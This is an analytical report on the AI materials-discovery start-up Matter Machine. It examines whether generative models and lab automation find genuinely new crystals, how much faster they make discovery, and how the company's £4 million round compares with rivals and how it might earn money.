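In *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (March 2026), Zhang, Lee and colleagues tested two of these models on a newly determined structure. They grew crystals of GdNiSn4 and LuNiSn4, metallic compounds of nickel and tin with gadolinium or lutetium, in molten tin at Princeton University. X-ray diffraction showed that both have a structure type nobody had reported before.

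The crystal alternates layers of gadolinium and tin with layers of nickel and tin. Chemists already knew both kinds of layer from other compounds. Each gadolinium–tin layer is shifted sideways by a quarter of a repeating unit from the one below. On its own, the nickel–tin layer forms only under very high pressure, but the gadolinium–tin layers give its crowded atoms more room.

The compounds are a good test because their stability is not in doubt. DFT calculations put GdNiSn4 on the hull and LuNiSn4 only 2.9 meV per atom above it. They also show that the new structure is at least 36 meV per atom lower in energy than an older proposal for LuNiSn4. If a model had suggested the right arrangement, a routine calculation would have shown it was worth pursuing.

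The repeating unit has 48 atoms, too many for the standard version of MatterGen, so the team retrained it on crystals with up to 52. For each compound, they gave it the formula and generated 10,000 structures. None matched, even after they relaxed the criteria twice.

The team gave DiffCSP++, which builds crystals with a symmetry chosen in advance, much more information: the formula, the symmetry and the correct pattern of atomic sites out of 465,335 possibilities. It still produced no match under the normal criteria in 10,000 attempts per compound. Under the loosest criteria, it produced 10 near misses for GdNiSn4 and 18 for LuNiSn4. Even the closest had an angle in the repeating unit that was off by about 15 degrees.

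This was a harsh test. The retrained MatterGen was trained on 27,380 structures, less than a twentieth of the number used for Microsoft's version, and it scored worse on the standard measure of stable, unique and new crystals. The team also didn't let the atoms in generated structures settle before comparing them with the real ones. Some of DiffCSP++'s near misses might have settled into the right structure, and DFT calculations could then have identified it by its low energy. That probably wouldn't have helped MatterGen, which had no near misses.

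The number of attempts matters too. If MatterGen had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the structure each time, a run of 10,000 would still fail 37% of the time. Finding no matches in 10,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, so a much longer run might succeed. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025), which compared MatterGen with simpler methods, MatterGen took about nine seconds to generate a structure on one graphics processor, so 10,000 structures would take just over a day. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that the models can never find the structure.

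The test also covers only one family of compounds and includes no conventional search for comparison. The Liverpool group's 2021 search might have failed as well, because it only allowed repeating units up to 13 ångströms along each side, and the longest side of GdNiSn4's is 14.3 ångströms.

Zhang and colleagues argue that AI needs the rules chemists use, such as which layers fit together and how they line up. This resembles the Liverpool approach, in which chemists proposed the packing of Li7Si2S7I before the computer searched for compositions. But the Princeton chemists found GdNiSn4 by exploratory synthesis and explained the structure afterwards. Their explanation is convincing, but they haven't shown that anyone could have used it to predict the structure.

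Databases contributed to the problem. In 2000, chemists reported LuNiSn4 with a simpler structure that placed some tin atoms impossibly close together. The Materials Project lists six related compounds with that structure and has no entry for GdNiSn4. Models trained on such entries will repeat the mistake. As *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* notes, the databases also contain far more examples of some structure types than others, so a rare arrangement of layers has little influence on what a model learns.

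Two of the co-authors, Daniel Widdowson and Vitaliy Kurlin, work at Liverpool's Materials Innovation Factory, where Matter Machine has its headquarters. They compared the new structure with those in existing databases but did not run the AI tests. In their comparison, two unrelated compounds had the same symmetry and pattern of sites as GdNiSn4 but very different arrangements of atoms. Counting prototypes by symmetry and site pattern could therefore miss a new structure, as well as count a known one as new.

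### The case for variants

New structures are scientifically interesting, but customers usually want better performance. Antypov and colleagues acknowledge that variants can outperform the original material, as the later argyrodites do, and that nobody should expect a first discovery to beat the best existing materials immediately. Cheetham and Seshadri draw a similar lesson from an earlier study of major advances, including lithium-ion batteries. Most of those advances came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew, which is an argument for a bigger catalogue even if it contains few new structures.

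Broad search is also faster than laboratory work. A day of computing can produce thousands of candidates, while the Liverpool chemists had to heat one sample of Li7Si2S7I for four days. Even if only a few of those candidates are good, the search may still be worthwhile, provided that somebody can identify them.

GNoME's calculations also moved at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials off the convex hull, which could save chemists from trying to make some of them. Merchant and colleagues used the data to train a fast model of the forces between atoms, with which they predicted which of 623 unfamiliar compositions would conduct ions well. The Liverpool group can benefit from such work, and its own FUSE program already uses output from a generative model. Broad and narrow search are therefore less opposed than they seem from the argument over numbers. A small company could use public data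 and models to choose where to look, then spend its money on experiments.

The Liverpool group now has a commercial reason to stress the difference between new structures and variants. Antypov and colleagues, including Rosseinsky, published their critique in April 2025, 18 months before Matter Machine announced its funding. If investors believe that large-scale computing mostly produces variants, a small company with experienced chemists looks more attractive next to richer rivals.

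That interest does not make the argument wrong, and most of its examples are easy to check. Cheetham and Seshadri reached similar conclusions about GNoME a year earlier, and Negishi and Walsh used a different method to reach them about generative models. Some of the other critics are less independent than they appear. Juelsholt presented the MatterGen critique, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2025), in a Materials Innovation Factory seminar series. Kurlin has published with Rosseinsky. Leslie Schoop, who led the Princeton work, had already criticised computational prediction and robotic synthesis in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

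The group has stronger evidence about what broad searches have failed to find than about whether a narrow search does better for the same money. This is because nobody has run both kinds of search on the same budget and compared the materials synthesised in the lab.

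## How much faster can AI and automation make materials discovery?

Making and testing materials is now the slow part of discovery, whether a company searches broadly or narrowly. AI can choose a candidate and compute its properties in minutes, but making and identifying a sample takes days or weeks. Turning a new material into a product can take many years.

IP Group says Matter Machine's technology will "dramatically accelerate" the identification and optimisation of materials, but it gives no figure. *Where AI Meets Chemistry* (2025), a University of Liverpool article about the university's work with the chipmaker Nvidia, says that what once took years now takes weeks or months. The article does not name any material found that quickly.

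### Where the time goes

In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) connected a commercial AI coding assistant to their database of about 15 million DFT calculations and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions between stable compounds. They asked it for a cheap, non-toxic material that nobody had tried in a solar cell. The assistant took 4 minutes and 20 seconds to pick one and plan how to make it.

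The assistant first chose SrSnS2 but dropped it because forming the compound from SrS and SnS would release only 6 meV per atom, so the strontium and tin would probably mix at random in a furnace. It settled on Sr2ZnP2, which chemists had made once, in 2011, with half the zinc sites empty. A fuller calculation later supported the assistant's estimate of which light the material would absorb.

No calculation can confirm that the recipe works, though. Pires and colleagues say that checking a synthesis takes a laboratory and often weeks of work. They also found that ranking recipes by the energy their reactions release did worse than chance at identifying the ones chemists use. The most energetic reactions tend to need ingredients, such as reactive metals and peroxides, that chemists avoid handling in air.

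The time it takes to make a sample varies widely. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, holds its samples at full temperature for four hours and scans each with X-rays for eight minutes (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). At the University of Florida, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues melted their ingredients together quickly with an electric arc, but then kept some samples at 1,000°C for a week (2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*). A chemist may have to repeat any of these steps many times.

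It is harder to put a figure on scaling up production or qualifying a material (proving that it performs reliably enough for customers to use), because both depend on the product. The lithium argyrodites give some idea of how long the whole process can take. Chemists have known about them for 18 years, but solid electrolytes of any kind are still rare in commercial batteries.

Lead-halide perovskites, which absorb light in experimental solar cells, needed far less research than older thin-film materials to achieve similar improvements, according to *Accelerating Materials Development via Automation, Machine Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2018). Researchers can make them from solution, and they still work well when their crystals contain defects. A company could therefore save years by choosing a material that is easy to process, even if choosing it takes longer.

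### What a tenfold speed-up would save

Suppose it takes 15 years to get from the start of a search to a product on sale, and that discovery accounts for two of them. These are round numbers for illustration, not Matter Machine's. If discovery becomes s times faster, the total in years is:

15 − 2 × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 10, discovery takes 0.2 years instead of two, and the total falls to 13.2 years.

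| Change | Years to a product | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | None |
| Discovery ten times faster | 13.2 | 12% |
| Discovery takes no time at all | 13.0 | 13% |
| Development 20% faster | 12.4 | 17% |
| Discovery ten times faster and development 20% faster | 10.6 | 29% |

A modest improvement in the 13 years of development would save more time than a perfect search. Faster discovery matters more when development is short. For a catalyst that fits into an existing chemical plant, discovery might take two years out of five, and the same tenfold speed-up in discovery would save 36% of the total time.

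Avoiding failures could save more time than speeding up discovery. Suppose a company gives up on its first material after three years of development and has to start again. At the original discovery speed, this adds five years, for a total of 20. With discovery ten times faster, it adds 3.2 years to 13.2, for a total of 16.4. A company that searched at the original speed but picked the right material first time would finish sooner, in 15 years.

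Matter Machine's strongest case may therefore be the quality of its choices rather than their speed. A better material can also be worth a longer wait. If a new electrolyte lets a car charge in half the time, a battery maker may not much mind whether the discovery took two years or two months.

### Automating work with powders

Drug companies have used robots to handle liquids for years, but solid-state chemists work mostly with powders, which vary in density, hardness and how easily they flow. They have to weigh several powders, grind them together, heat the mixture and measure the product. If the powders are poorly mixed, parts of the sample will have the wrong composition. *High-Throughput Methods in Materials Science (Part I)* (2026) calls uniform mixing a key challenge for automated work, and *Synthesis‐Driven Functionality in High‐Entropy Materials* (2025) says that ceramics researchers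 still rarely use powder-dispensing machines.

Rosseinsky's group got around the problem by grinding each powder in water to make a slurry, as Hampson, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *A high throughput synthetic workflow for solid state synthesis of oxides*. A robot mixes the slurries in the required proportions and puts 0.2 millilitres of each mixture into a plastic tray with 12 wells. Researchers freeze-dry and press the trays, then put them in a furnace, where the plastic burns away and leaves 12 small discs in their original positions. They set the discs in resin, and an X-ray machine scans them one after another overnight. After the mixing stage, nobody has to handle the samples one at a time.

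In one trial, the group made 48 compositions of barium, yttrium, tin and oxygen and heated each at four temperatures, producing 192 samples in three weeks. Hampson and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate working by hand processes 10 to 20 compositions a week. If the undergraduate heats each composition at only one temperature, the new workflow was three to six times faster. It also left the researcher time for other tasks.

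The robot can prepare 480 samples a day, but the X-ray machine can measure only 48, so a second X-ray machine would increase output more than a second robot.

Each batch also takes eight days from grinding to analysis, however many samples it contains. This delay matters when one result determines what to make next. The search that led to Li3.3SnS3.3Cl0.7 involved very few samples but needed at least three such rounds, which would take at least 24 days in the automated workflow. Hampson and colleagues think they could halve the eight days with quicker freezing and a faster-setting resin. The workflow's main strength is testing many samples at once, which is less necessary when a good prediction narrows the search.

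The 192 samples contained no unknown materials. A follow-up with 40 samples was a useful check of the method but produced only a small discovery. It extended a known solid solution, raising the share of tin that yttrium can replace from 50% to 56%.

The workflow also requires ingredients that survive in water. It handles most metals as oxides, carbonates or oxalates, but many sulfides do not survive, so the group would need a different liquid and modified equipment to make materials related to Li7Si2S7I this way. Hampson and colleagues kept some steps manual so that a chemist could look at the samples along the way and change the plan.

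Another Liverpool team, Lunt and colleagues, automated the X-ray stage in 2024 with several robots that prepare samples, carry them and collect the data in 12 steps. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (2026) uses this system as an example of how far laboratory robots have come, but warns that most such systems follow rigid procedures and need people to step in when something fails. If a system fails overnight and has to wait for a chemist, much of the benefit of running it overnight is lost.

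### The A-Lab and its correction

The A-Lab goes further than either Liverpool system because its software also chooses which experiments to run. Szymanski and colleagues gave it a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable. For each compound, AI models trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and took an X-ray pattern, and other software interpreted the pattern.

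When less than half the product was the target, another program looked for a better route. For CaFe2P2O9, the first recipes formed two intermediate compounds that left only 8 meV per atom to drive the last step. The program found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

In November 2023, the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. Four months later, Leeman and colleagues reviewed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. About two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the targets. In other cases, a mixture of known materials fit the X-ray pattern better than the target did.

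Leeman and colleagues traced many of the errors to how the software tested its results. It checked whether the target material could explain the X-ray pattern, whereas a chemist would first try to explain the pattern with known materials. An ordered structure also has lower symmetry, which leaves more numbers to adjust, so the structure can fit the data well even when it is wrong.

The A-Lab team's 2026 *Author Correction* removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four others as inconclusive, which leaves 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. The team also said that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. A target still counts as a success if its atoms are partly disordered.

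The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, but the A-Lab is still an impressive piece of automation. It ran 353 experiments in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made roughly two of its targets a day. Only 30% of the recipes worked. Of the 17 targets it failed to make, 11 involved slow reactions, and the researchers obtained two of those by regrinding the samples themselves and heating them to a higher temperature. These steps are routine for a chemist, but the A-Lab's software could not choose them.

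Later platforms still need good measurement. *AURORA* (2025) describes a robot that makes perovskites from solution and tests how they emit light, but its designers had not yet added the X-ray equipment to identify what it made. The A-Lab dispute suggests that identifying the product is the hardest part to automate. For a company selling new materials, a false discovery is worse than a slow one, because a customer might spend months on it before anyone notices.

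### How often do the predictions work?

A fast laboratory is less useful if most of its targets are bad. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable. They made three new compounds with a predicted ordered structure (GdPt2Ge, TiPt5Si and ZrPt5Si). Ten other targets formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, and 11 produced a mixture of other materials. The rest included known compounds, unexpected structures and samples the team could not identify.

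Screening the targets for disorder would have removed many of the failures with little computation. An existing AI model estimates from the composition alone how likely a material is to be disordered. At least 14 of the 34 targets had a probability above 50%, and none of those formed the predicted structure. Leaving out those 14 would have raised the success rate from 9% to 15% without losing any of the three new compounds. The 50% cut-off was chosen with hindsight, but disorder is common enough that a similar filter should help elsewhere.

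Choosing the chemistry carefully can help much more, although it does not guarantee success. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier search by Gautier and colleagues, who studied one well-understood family of compounds and did their own calculations for the competing materials. Fifteen of the 16 predictions they tested were right. Narayan and colleagues took a similar approach to sulfides and selenides, and none of their 15 candidates formed. Gautier's result supports the Liverpool group's preference for a narrow search guided by chemists. However, Narayan's result shows that a similar search can fail even among sulfides, where the group has had its best-known success.

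### The evidence on productivity

For a few months, one study seemed to show how much AI could help an industrial materials laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool to them in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

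The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student, disowned the paper in May 2025. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), it said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Two MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on the findings. The figures had already spread widely and may still appear in investors' presentations.

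The best recent evidence is self-reported and covers science in general. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would leave room for about a fifth more work, which is a large gain for an office tool but far less than a tenfold speed-up.

About 44% of the respondents also said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, according to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for about 41% and shrunk for about 25%. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

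The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, and several of the researchers work for Google, which sells it. Both facts would tend to exaggerate the time saved, but they are less likely to explain the backlogs, which reflect poorly on AI. A longer list of hypotheses can help scientists if they test the best ones first, but they need a reliable way to rank them.

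The gains may be modest because of what scientists use AI for. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use, and neither shortens laboratory steps such as heating a sample in a furnace. Matter Machine's plan to combine prediction with automated experiments at least addresses the right problem, though the company has not published any throughput figures.

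### The Materials Innovation Factory and AIM-HI

Matter Machine is based at the Materials Innovation Factory, an £81 million research centre that the University of Liverpool created with the consumer goods company Unilever. The factory opened in 2018 and has since brought in more than £120 million in competitive grants, according to KQ Liverpool's *University of Liverpool unveils plans to establish UK's flagship AI-driven materials discovery centre*. Andrew Cooper, the factory's academic director, is known for building a mobile robot chemist.

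*Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (2024) describes a later system in which mobile robots carry samples between a synthesis machine and the instruments that analyse them. This system makes molecules in solution, so it would not help much with grinding and heating powders. But robots that move between ordinary instruments could let a small company automate a shared laboratory without rebuilding it.

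The university also plans a £100 million AI Materials Hub for Innovation (AIM-HI), with laboratories and an incubator for joint work with industry. It would form part of a new £111 million chemistry building, due to open in 2031. The university estimates that the hub will create or support up to 900 jobs. It had not yet secured the funding when it announced the plan, saying the money "will be secured from multiple sources, including industry". The head of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, has since toured the Materials Innovation Factory. The university's account of the visit, *University showcases AI materials discovery excellence during UKRI CEO visit*, mentions the plans for AIM-HI but no grant.

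IP Group says that Matter Machine "contributes to" the AIM-HI programme, which could mean anything from advice to joint research. It does not say that the programme will give the company money or laboratory space. A building that opens in 2031 will probably come too late for the work the £4 million is meant to fund.

The existing Factory matters more, but Matter Machine's terms for using it are also private. An office there does not necessarily come with time on the university's X-ray machines or the right to use the oxide workflow. If Matter Machine has to wait behind academics for an instrument that can measure 48 samples a day, the wait could limit its speed more than its AI does.

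## Is £4 million enough, and how could the company earn money?

The £4 million is probably enough to run a 20-person company for about two years. That gives Matter Machine time to make some new materials and win a first industrial partner, but not to bring a material to market. Neither the company nor its investors have named a customer. Ingham reports that Sanghera is pursuing partnerships with industry and will try to raise more money.

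### How long the money could last

Matter Machine has not published its headcount or its costs. Suppose it employs 20 people and each costs £100,000 a year, including salary, taxes, laboratory space, chemicals and computing. It would then spend £2 million a year. The estimate is sensitive to those assumptions:

| Assumption | Net spending per year | How long £4 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 staff | £1.0 million | 48 months |
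| 20 staff | £2.0 million | 24 months |
| 20 staff, plus £500,000 a year for extra equipment | £2.5 million | 19 months |
| 30 staff, plus £500,000 a year for extra equipment | £3.5 million | 14 months |
| 20 staff, with £500,000 a year from customers | £1.5 million | 32 months |

If the company grew steadily from five to 20 people over its first year, that year would cost £1.25 million, and the £4 million would last about 28 months. But the company will have to seek more money before then. If the next funding round takes six months to arrange, a company with 24 months of cash has 18 months to produce results that impress investors. That is enough time for about 68 of the eight-day rounds in the Liverpool oxide workflow, run one after another, which should be enough to explore several phase fields, but it is a short time in which to prove that a battery material survives years of use.

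Grants could make the money last longer. Meta Additive, an earlier Liverpool spin-out that works on 3D printing, won £1.2 million from the public agency Innovate UK, according to the University of Liverpool. That amount would fund a 20-person Matter Machine for about seven months. The AIM-HI programme, to which Matter Machine contributes, has secured £15 million of public money and more than £30 million in private-sector match funding, as Bionow reported in *University of Liverpool awarded over £23M to turbocharge regional economic growth*. Its subjects include catalysis and materials for net zero, so joint projects with Matter Machine are plausible, though nobody has announced one.

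### How the round compares

The two largest American companies in this field are Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences. Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the scientists behind GNoME, founded Periodic in 2025. The share-trading platform Forge lists a $750 million round for it in June 2026, at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Lila, founded in 2023, had raised $550 million by October 2025 and was then valued at more than $1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). By June 2026 it was in talks to raise about $2 billion more at a valuation of about $8.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).

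Apoello, another spin-out from Liverpool's chemistry department, raised far less than Matter Machine. It received £470,000 in February 2026, including £150,000 from the University of Liverpool. Other companies have raised more. Discovered Materials, a San Francisco company looking for materials for computer chips, raised $9 million in August, according to Evertiq's *US startup Discovered Materials closes $9 million seed round* (2026). Orbital Industries raised $50 million, as Kahn reported in *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials* (2026).

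The table converts dollars at an assumed rate of $1.35 to the pound. Companies normally raise a seed round first, then Series A, then Series B.

| Company | Round | Amount raised | In pounds | Multiple of Matter Machine's round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apoello | Pre-seed, 2026 | £470,000 | £0.47 million | 0.1 |
| Matter Machine | Pre-Series A, 2026 | £4 million | £4 million | 1 |
| Discovered Materials | Seed, 2026 | $9 million | £6.7 million | 1.7 |
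| CuspAI | Seed, 2024 | $30 million | £22 million | 6 |
| Orbital Industries | Series B, 2026 | $50 million | £37 million | 9 |
| CuspAI | Series A, 2025 | $100 million | £74 million | 19 |
| Periodic Labs | Seed, 2025 | $300 million | £222 million | 56 |
| Lila Sciences | Series A, 2025 | $350 million | £259 million | 65 |
| CuspAI | Series B, 2026 | $450 million | £333 million | 83 |
| Periodic Labs | Series A, 2026 | $750 million | £556 million | 139 |

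It is fairer to compare Matter Machine's £4 million with the $30 million that CuspAI raised in 2024, when it was new, than with CuspAI's much larger latest round, which was its third. Fortune (2025) put CuspAI's valuation at $520 million a year later, and its valuation has since risen fivefold to $2.6 billion. The gap with Periodic is harder to explain, because Periodic's first round was 56 times as large as Matter Machine's.

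The rivals are also buying different things. Periodic released its first model in September 2026. It has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the company refined it on data from its own laboratory in California. Lila Sciences says it will spend its money on "AI Science Factories", where AI controls many instruments. The published Liverpool methods are much cheaper to run. A search of one phase field needs hundreds of probe structures and doesn't require a new trillion-parameter model. Matter Machine can also start in a building that already has furnaces and X-ray machines, if it can get time on them.

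Periodic's reason for building a laboratory also applies to Matter Machine. Fedus says published experiments are a poor source of training data, according to 机器之心 in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Two groups can get different results from the same experiment, papers leave out details of the synthesis, and hardly anyone publishes failures, which is also why the VAE's false-lead rate is unknown. If Matter Machine keeps good records, its failed samples will be data that no rival has, though Periodic can afford to collect far more.

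Periodic's model should worry Matter Machine more than Periodic's funding. The model interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, a task that the A-Lab's software got wrong and in which experienced chemists still have an advantage. Periodic says the model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. According to Contrary Research, Periodic's first laboratory is designed for powder synthesis, so it works with the same kind of sample as Rosseinsky's group. Periodic's first goal is a better superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That leaves batteries and catalysts open to Matter Machine for now.

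### Would an American company have raised more?

Sanghera thinks £4 million is enough. He told Ingham that an American company would have "raised £20m to £30m in one hit", whereas Matter Machine will "breadcrumb it", meaning raise a series of small sums. He added that this was no bad thing.

He has a point about small rounds. If Matter Machine was worth £12 million before the round, selling £25 million of shares at once would have given investors about 68% of the company, instead of 25% for £4 million. If it now makes a valuable material, it can sell the next shares at a higher price. But it has to keep persuading investors, and one bad year in the laboratory or the stock market could leave it without cash.

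The evidence on the American advantage is mixed. Ingham cites figures from the UK government's Council for Science and Technology that put private funding for start-ups in the US at almost four times the British level, and at nine times for investments above £100 million. It is unclear whether these figures are adjusted for population. If they aren't, Britain does slightly better per person on the first measure, because the US has about five times as many people. The ninefold gap would be a disadvantage either way, but it concerns investments several times larger than the one Sanghera describes.

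The funding gap within Britain may matter as much to a Liverpool company. Based on the figures in Hickson's review, the average spin-out in London, Oxford or Cambridge raised a little over twice as much as the average one elsewhere. Some of that difference may be because those companies are better or work in more expensive fields, so it does not prove that investors neglect the north.

British companies can raise what Sanghera calls an American sum. Machenta, a robotics spin-out from Imperial College London, raised £40 million in seed funding (Carrillo, *Imperial robotics AI spinout Machenta breaks seed funding record raising £40 million*, 2026). That was a record for a British robotics start-up, so it is not typical, and the backers included Union Square Ventures, a New York firm. Machenta also trains its model entirely on simulated data, which avoids much of the cost of experiments. CuspAI,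 a British company that works on materials, is a closer match for Matter Machine. Its first round was about £22 million, which is within Sanghera's range.

Not all American companies raise that much. Discovered Materials raised less than £7 million in San Francisco, the easiest place in the world to raise money for AI. A good location in Britain doesn't guarantee a large round either. M-Spin, an Imperial spin-out that makes materials for batteries and fuel cells, started with £1.2 million, according to Eureka's *M-Spin launches with £1.2 million in seed funding*.

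IP Group's description of the Matter Machine round as oversubscribed also casts some doubt on Sanghera's remark, because it means British caution was not the only limit on the round's size. The company may have turned away only a trivial sum, or it may have preferred to sell fewer shares while its value was low. Sanghera is probably right that an American company with the same scientists and chief executive could have raised more, but the examples suggest that the founders' reputation in AI and the kind of product matter at least as much as the country.

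### Four possible sources of income

Matter Machine has not said what it will sell. There are four obvious possibilities, and it could combine them.

| Source of income | Who pays for scale-up | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Paid research | The customer | During the project |
| Software | The customer | From the first subscription |
| Licences and royalties | Usually the manufacturer | A little on signing, most of it once a product is on sale |
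| Making materials | Matter Machine | After it has built a plant and customers have approved the material |

Paid research plus a share of any later royalties looks like the best fit for a company with £4 million. The company and its investors have said little, but what they have said is consistent with larger ambitions. IP Group says the company "was founded to develop novel materials", which suggests that it wants to own some of them. Sanghera calls the opportunity "highly scalable", which fits software or royalties better than research for hire.

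### Paid research

In paid research, a manufacturer describes the material it needs and pays Matter Machine to look for it. The manufacturer then takes on the cost of producing it in bulk. Lila works roughly this way, selling research services to drug and materials companies instead of licensing its software, according to Sacra's *Lila Sciences*. But Lila was still admitting its first group of customers to its platform when it announced that it had raised $550 million, so even a very well-funded company can take a couple of years to start selling.

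A much smaller Liverpool company has shown that large firms will buy from a local spin-out. Atomik, which designs materials and manufacturing machines to order, had 12 staff when its customers included Unilever and Ricoh, according to TheBusinessDesk's *University spin-out will help manufacturers reduce cost, waste and bad social impact*. But Atomik sells a finished design, whereas a search for an unknown crystal may produce nothing.

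Income from paid research grows only as fast as the staff. Suppose a project occupies five people for a year, costs £500,000 and sells for £650,000. Three such projects would bring in £1.95 million, almost enough to cover the running costs of a 20-person company, but they would leave only five people to improve the platform. Customers who pay for the whole project will also normally want to own the result. Matter Machine could charge less in return for a royalty, or keep the rights to uses that the customer does not care about.

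Matter Machine may find it harder to win customers now that CuspAI has recruited so many potential ones. CuspAI's AI Materials Foundry, launched in July 2026, has more than 45 members, including Samsung, Hyundai and the chip-equipment makers Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, according to Dina. The members pool data, laboratories and computing power, which is different from paying for research. Samsung, Hyundai and Nvidia had invested in CuspAI the year before, directly or through their venture arms, so their membership is not independent evidence of demand. Still, companies like these are natural customers for new battery and electronic materials, and they already work with CuspAI.

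### Software

Software is the cheapest product to supply to additional customers. Subscribers would run the search themselves, make the samples and pay for everything that follows. Apoello is closer to this model. Its digital platform combines molecular data, modelling and help with buying the chemicals. It works mainly on carbon-based electronics, a related field, so it is not a direct competitor.

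Matter Machine would find it hard to charge for software. The Liverpool group has described its main methods in journals, the Materials Project is free, and a chemist can already connect a general-purpose AI assistant to a large database of calculations, as Pires and colleagues did.

Lists of candidates are also worth little without a laboratory. Discovered Materials built a benchmark that produced more than 500 computer-screened candidates, but software that graded their recipes rated only one as plausible enough to try, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026). The grader may be too strict, and the candidates came from a test of AI models rather than a search by experienced chemists. But a customer who had to sort through such a list would soon doubt it was worth paying for. Matter Machine's knowledge of synthesis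 is probably its most valuable asset, and a software subscription would leave most of it unsold.

### Making materials

A company that makes its own material keeps the whole profit but has to pay for the plant, the quality tests and years of work before the first large order. One example of the timescale is Concretene, a University of Manchester spin-out whose additive contains graphene, a form of carbon, and reduces the cement needed in concrete. LocalGlobe first invested in the company in 2022. Four years later, Concretene raised another £4.5 million to move from the laboratory to making the additive by the tonne, as Ingham reported in *Manchester graphene spin-out Concretene raises £4.5m in Series A* (2026).

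Concretene therefore needed more than Matter Machine's entire round for one step in scaling up one material. A solid electrolyte would probably cost more to scale up, because it has to be much purer and many sulfide electrolytes react with moist air.

CageCapture, a spin-out from Liverpool's chemistry department, is an example of the gap between a good material and a product. Its material captured formaldehyde, an indoor pollutant, better in the laboratory than existing methods. In 2020 the company was still looking for partners to help make it in bulk, according to KQ Liverpool's *University of Liverpool spin out company secures £300k*. Matter Machine might eventually sell small amounts of a very expensive material, such as a specialised catalyst, but it will need a manufacturer for anything a battery factory would buy by the tonne.

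### Licences and royalties

Matter Machine could discover and patent a material, then license it to a manufacturer for a fee. The manufacturer normally pays for scale-up, so the potential profit is large compared with what Matter Machine has to spend. The drawback is that Matter Machine would have to wait a long time for the income.

Suppose a manufacturer sells £100 million of a licensed material a year and pays a 3% royalty, or £3 million a year. A patent can last 20 years from the date of filing. If development takes ten of those years, royalties over the other ten total £30 million. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year would value those payments at only about £3.7 million today, even if success were certain. If one patented material in ten gets that far, each patented material is worth about £370,000 on average, which would cover just over two months of running costs for the 20-person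 company.

Royalties alone are therefore unlikely to support Matter Machine, unless it finds a material with sales closer to £1 billion a year or one that reaches the market quickly. A signing fee, and further payments when the material passes agreed tests, would bring in some of the money earlier. A patent could also make the company attractive to a buyer long before any royalties arrive.

### What a patent on a material covers

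A composition patent protects the material itself, usually through a formula in which the proportions can vary within stated limits. For example, a claim might cover Li7Si2−xGexS7I for any value of x between 0.1 and 1.2. The claim applies however a competitor makes the material. It is also easier to enforce than a patent on a manufacturing process, because X-ray diffraction can detect the patented crystal in a product, while the process is hidden inside the competitor's factory.

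To patent a material, an applicant must show that it is new, useful and not obvious to a specialist, and explain how to make it. A calculation gives the material's formula and structure but not a way to make it. Patent offices do not always require a sample, and American law allows predicted examples, but a patent on a material that nobody has made is easy to challenge.

A patent may also cover the wrong material. The Liverpool calculations pointed to Li3SnS3Cl, but a patent on that exact formula would not have covered the Li3.3SnS3.3Cl0.7 that the chemists isolated.

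Measurements also help show that a material isn't obvious. If a chemist replaces one element in a known crystal with a similar one, an examiner may say that any specialist would have tried it. The usual answer is to show that the new version performs unexpectedly well, which requires making and testing a sample. A material with a new structure is easier to defend, so Matter Machine has a commercial reason to look for new structures even though variants of known ones often perform better. Broad claims need evidence from across the range they cover. If the company tests only x = 0.5, a competitor may be free to sell x = 0.8. A workflow that makes 48 compositions at once would help provide that evidence.

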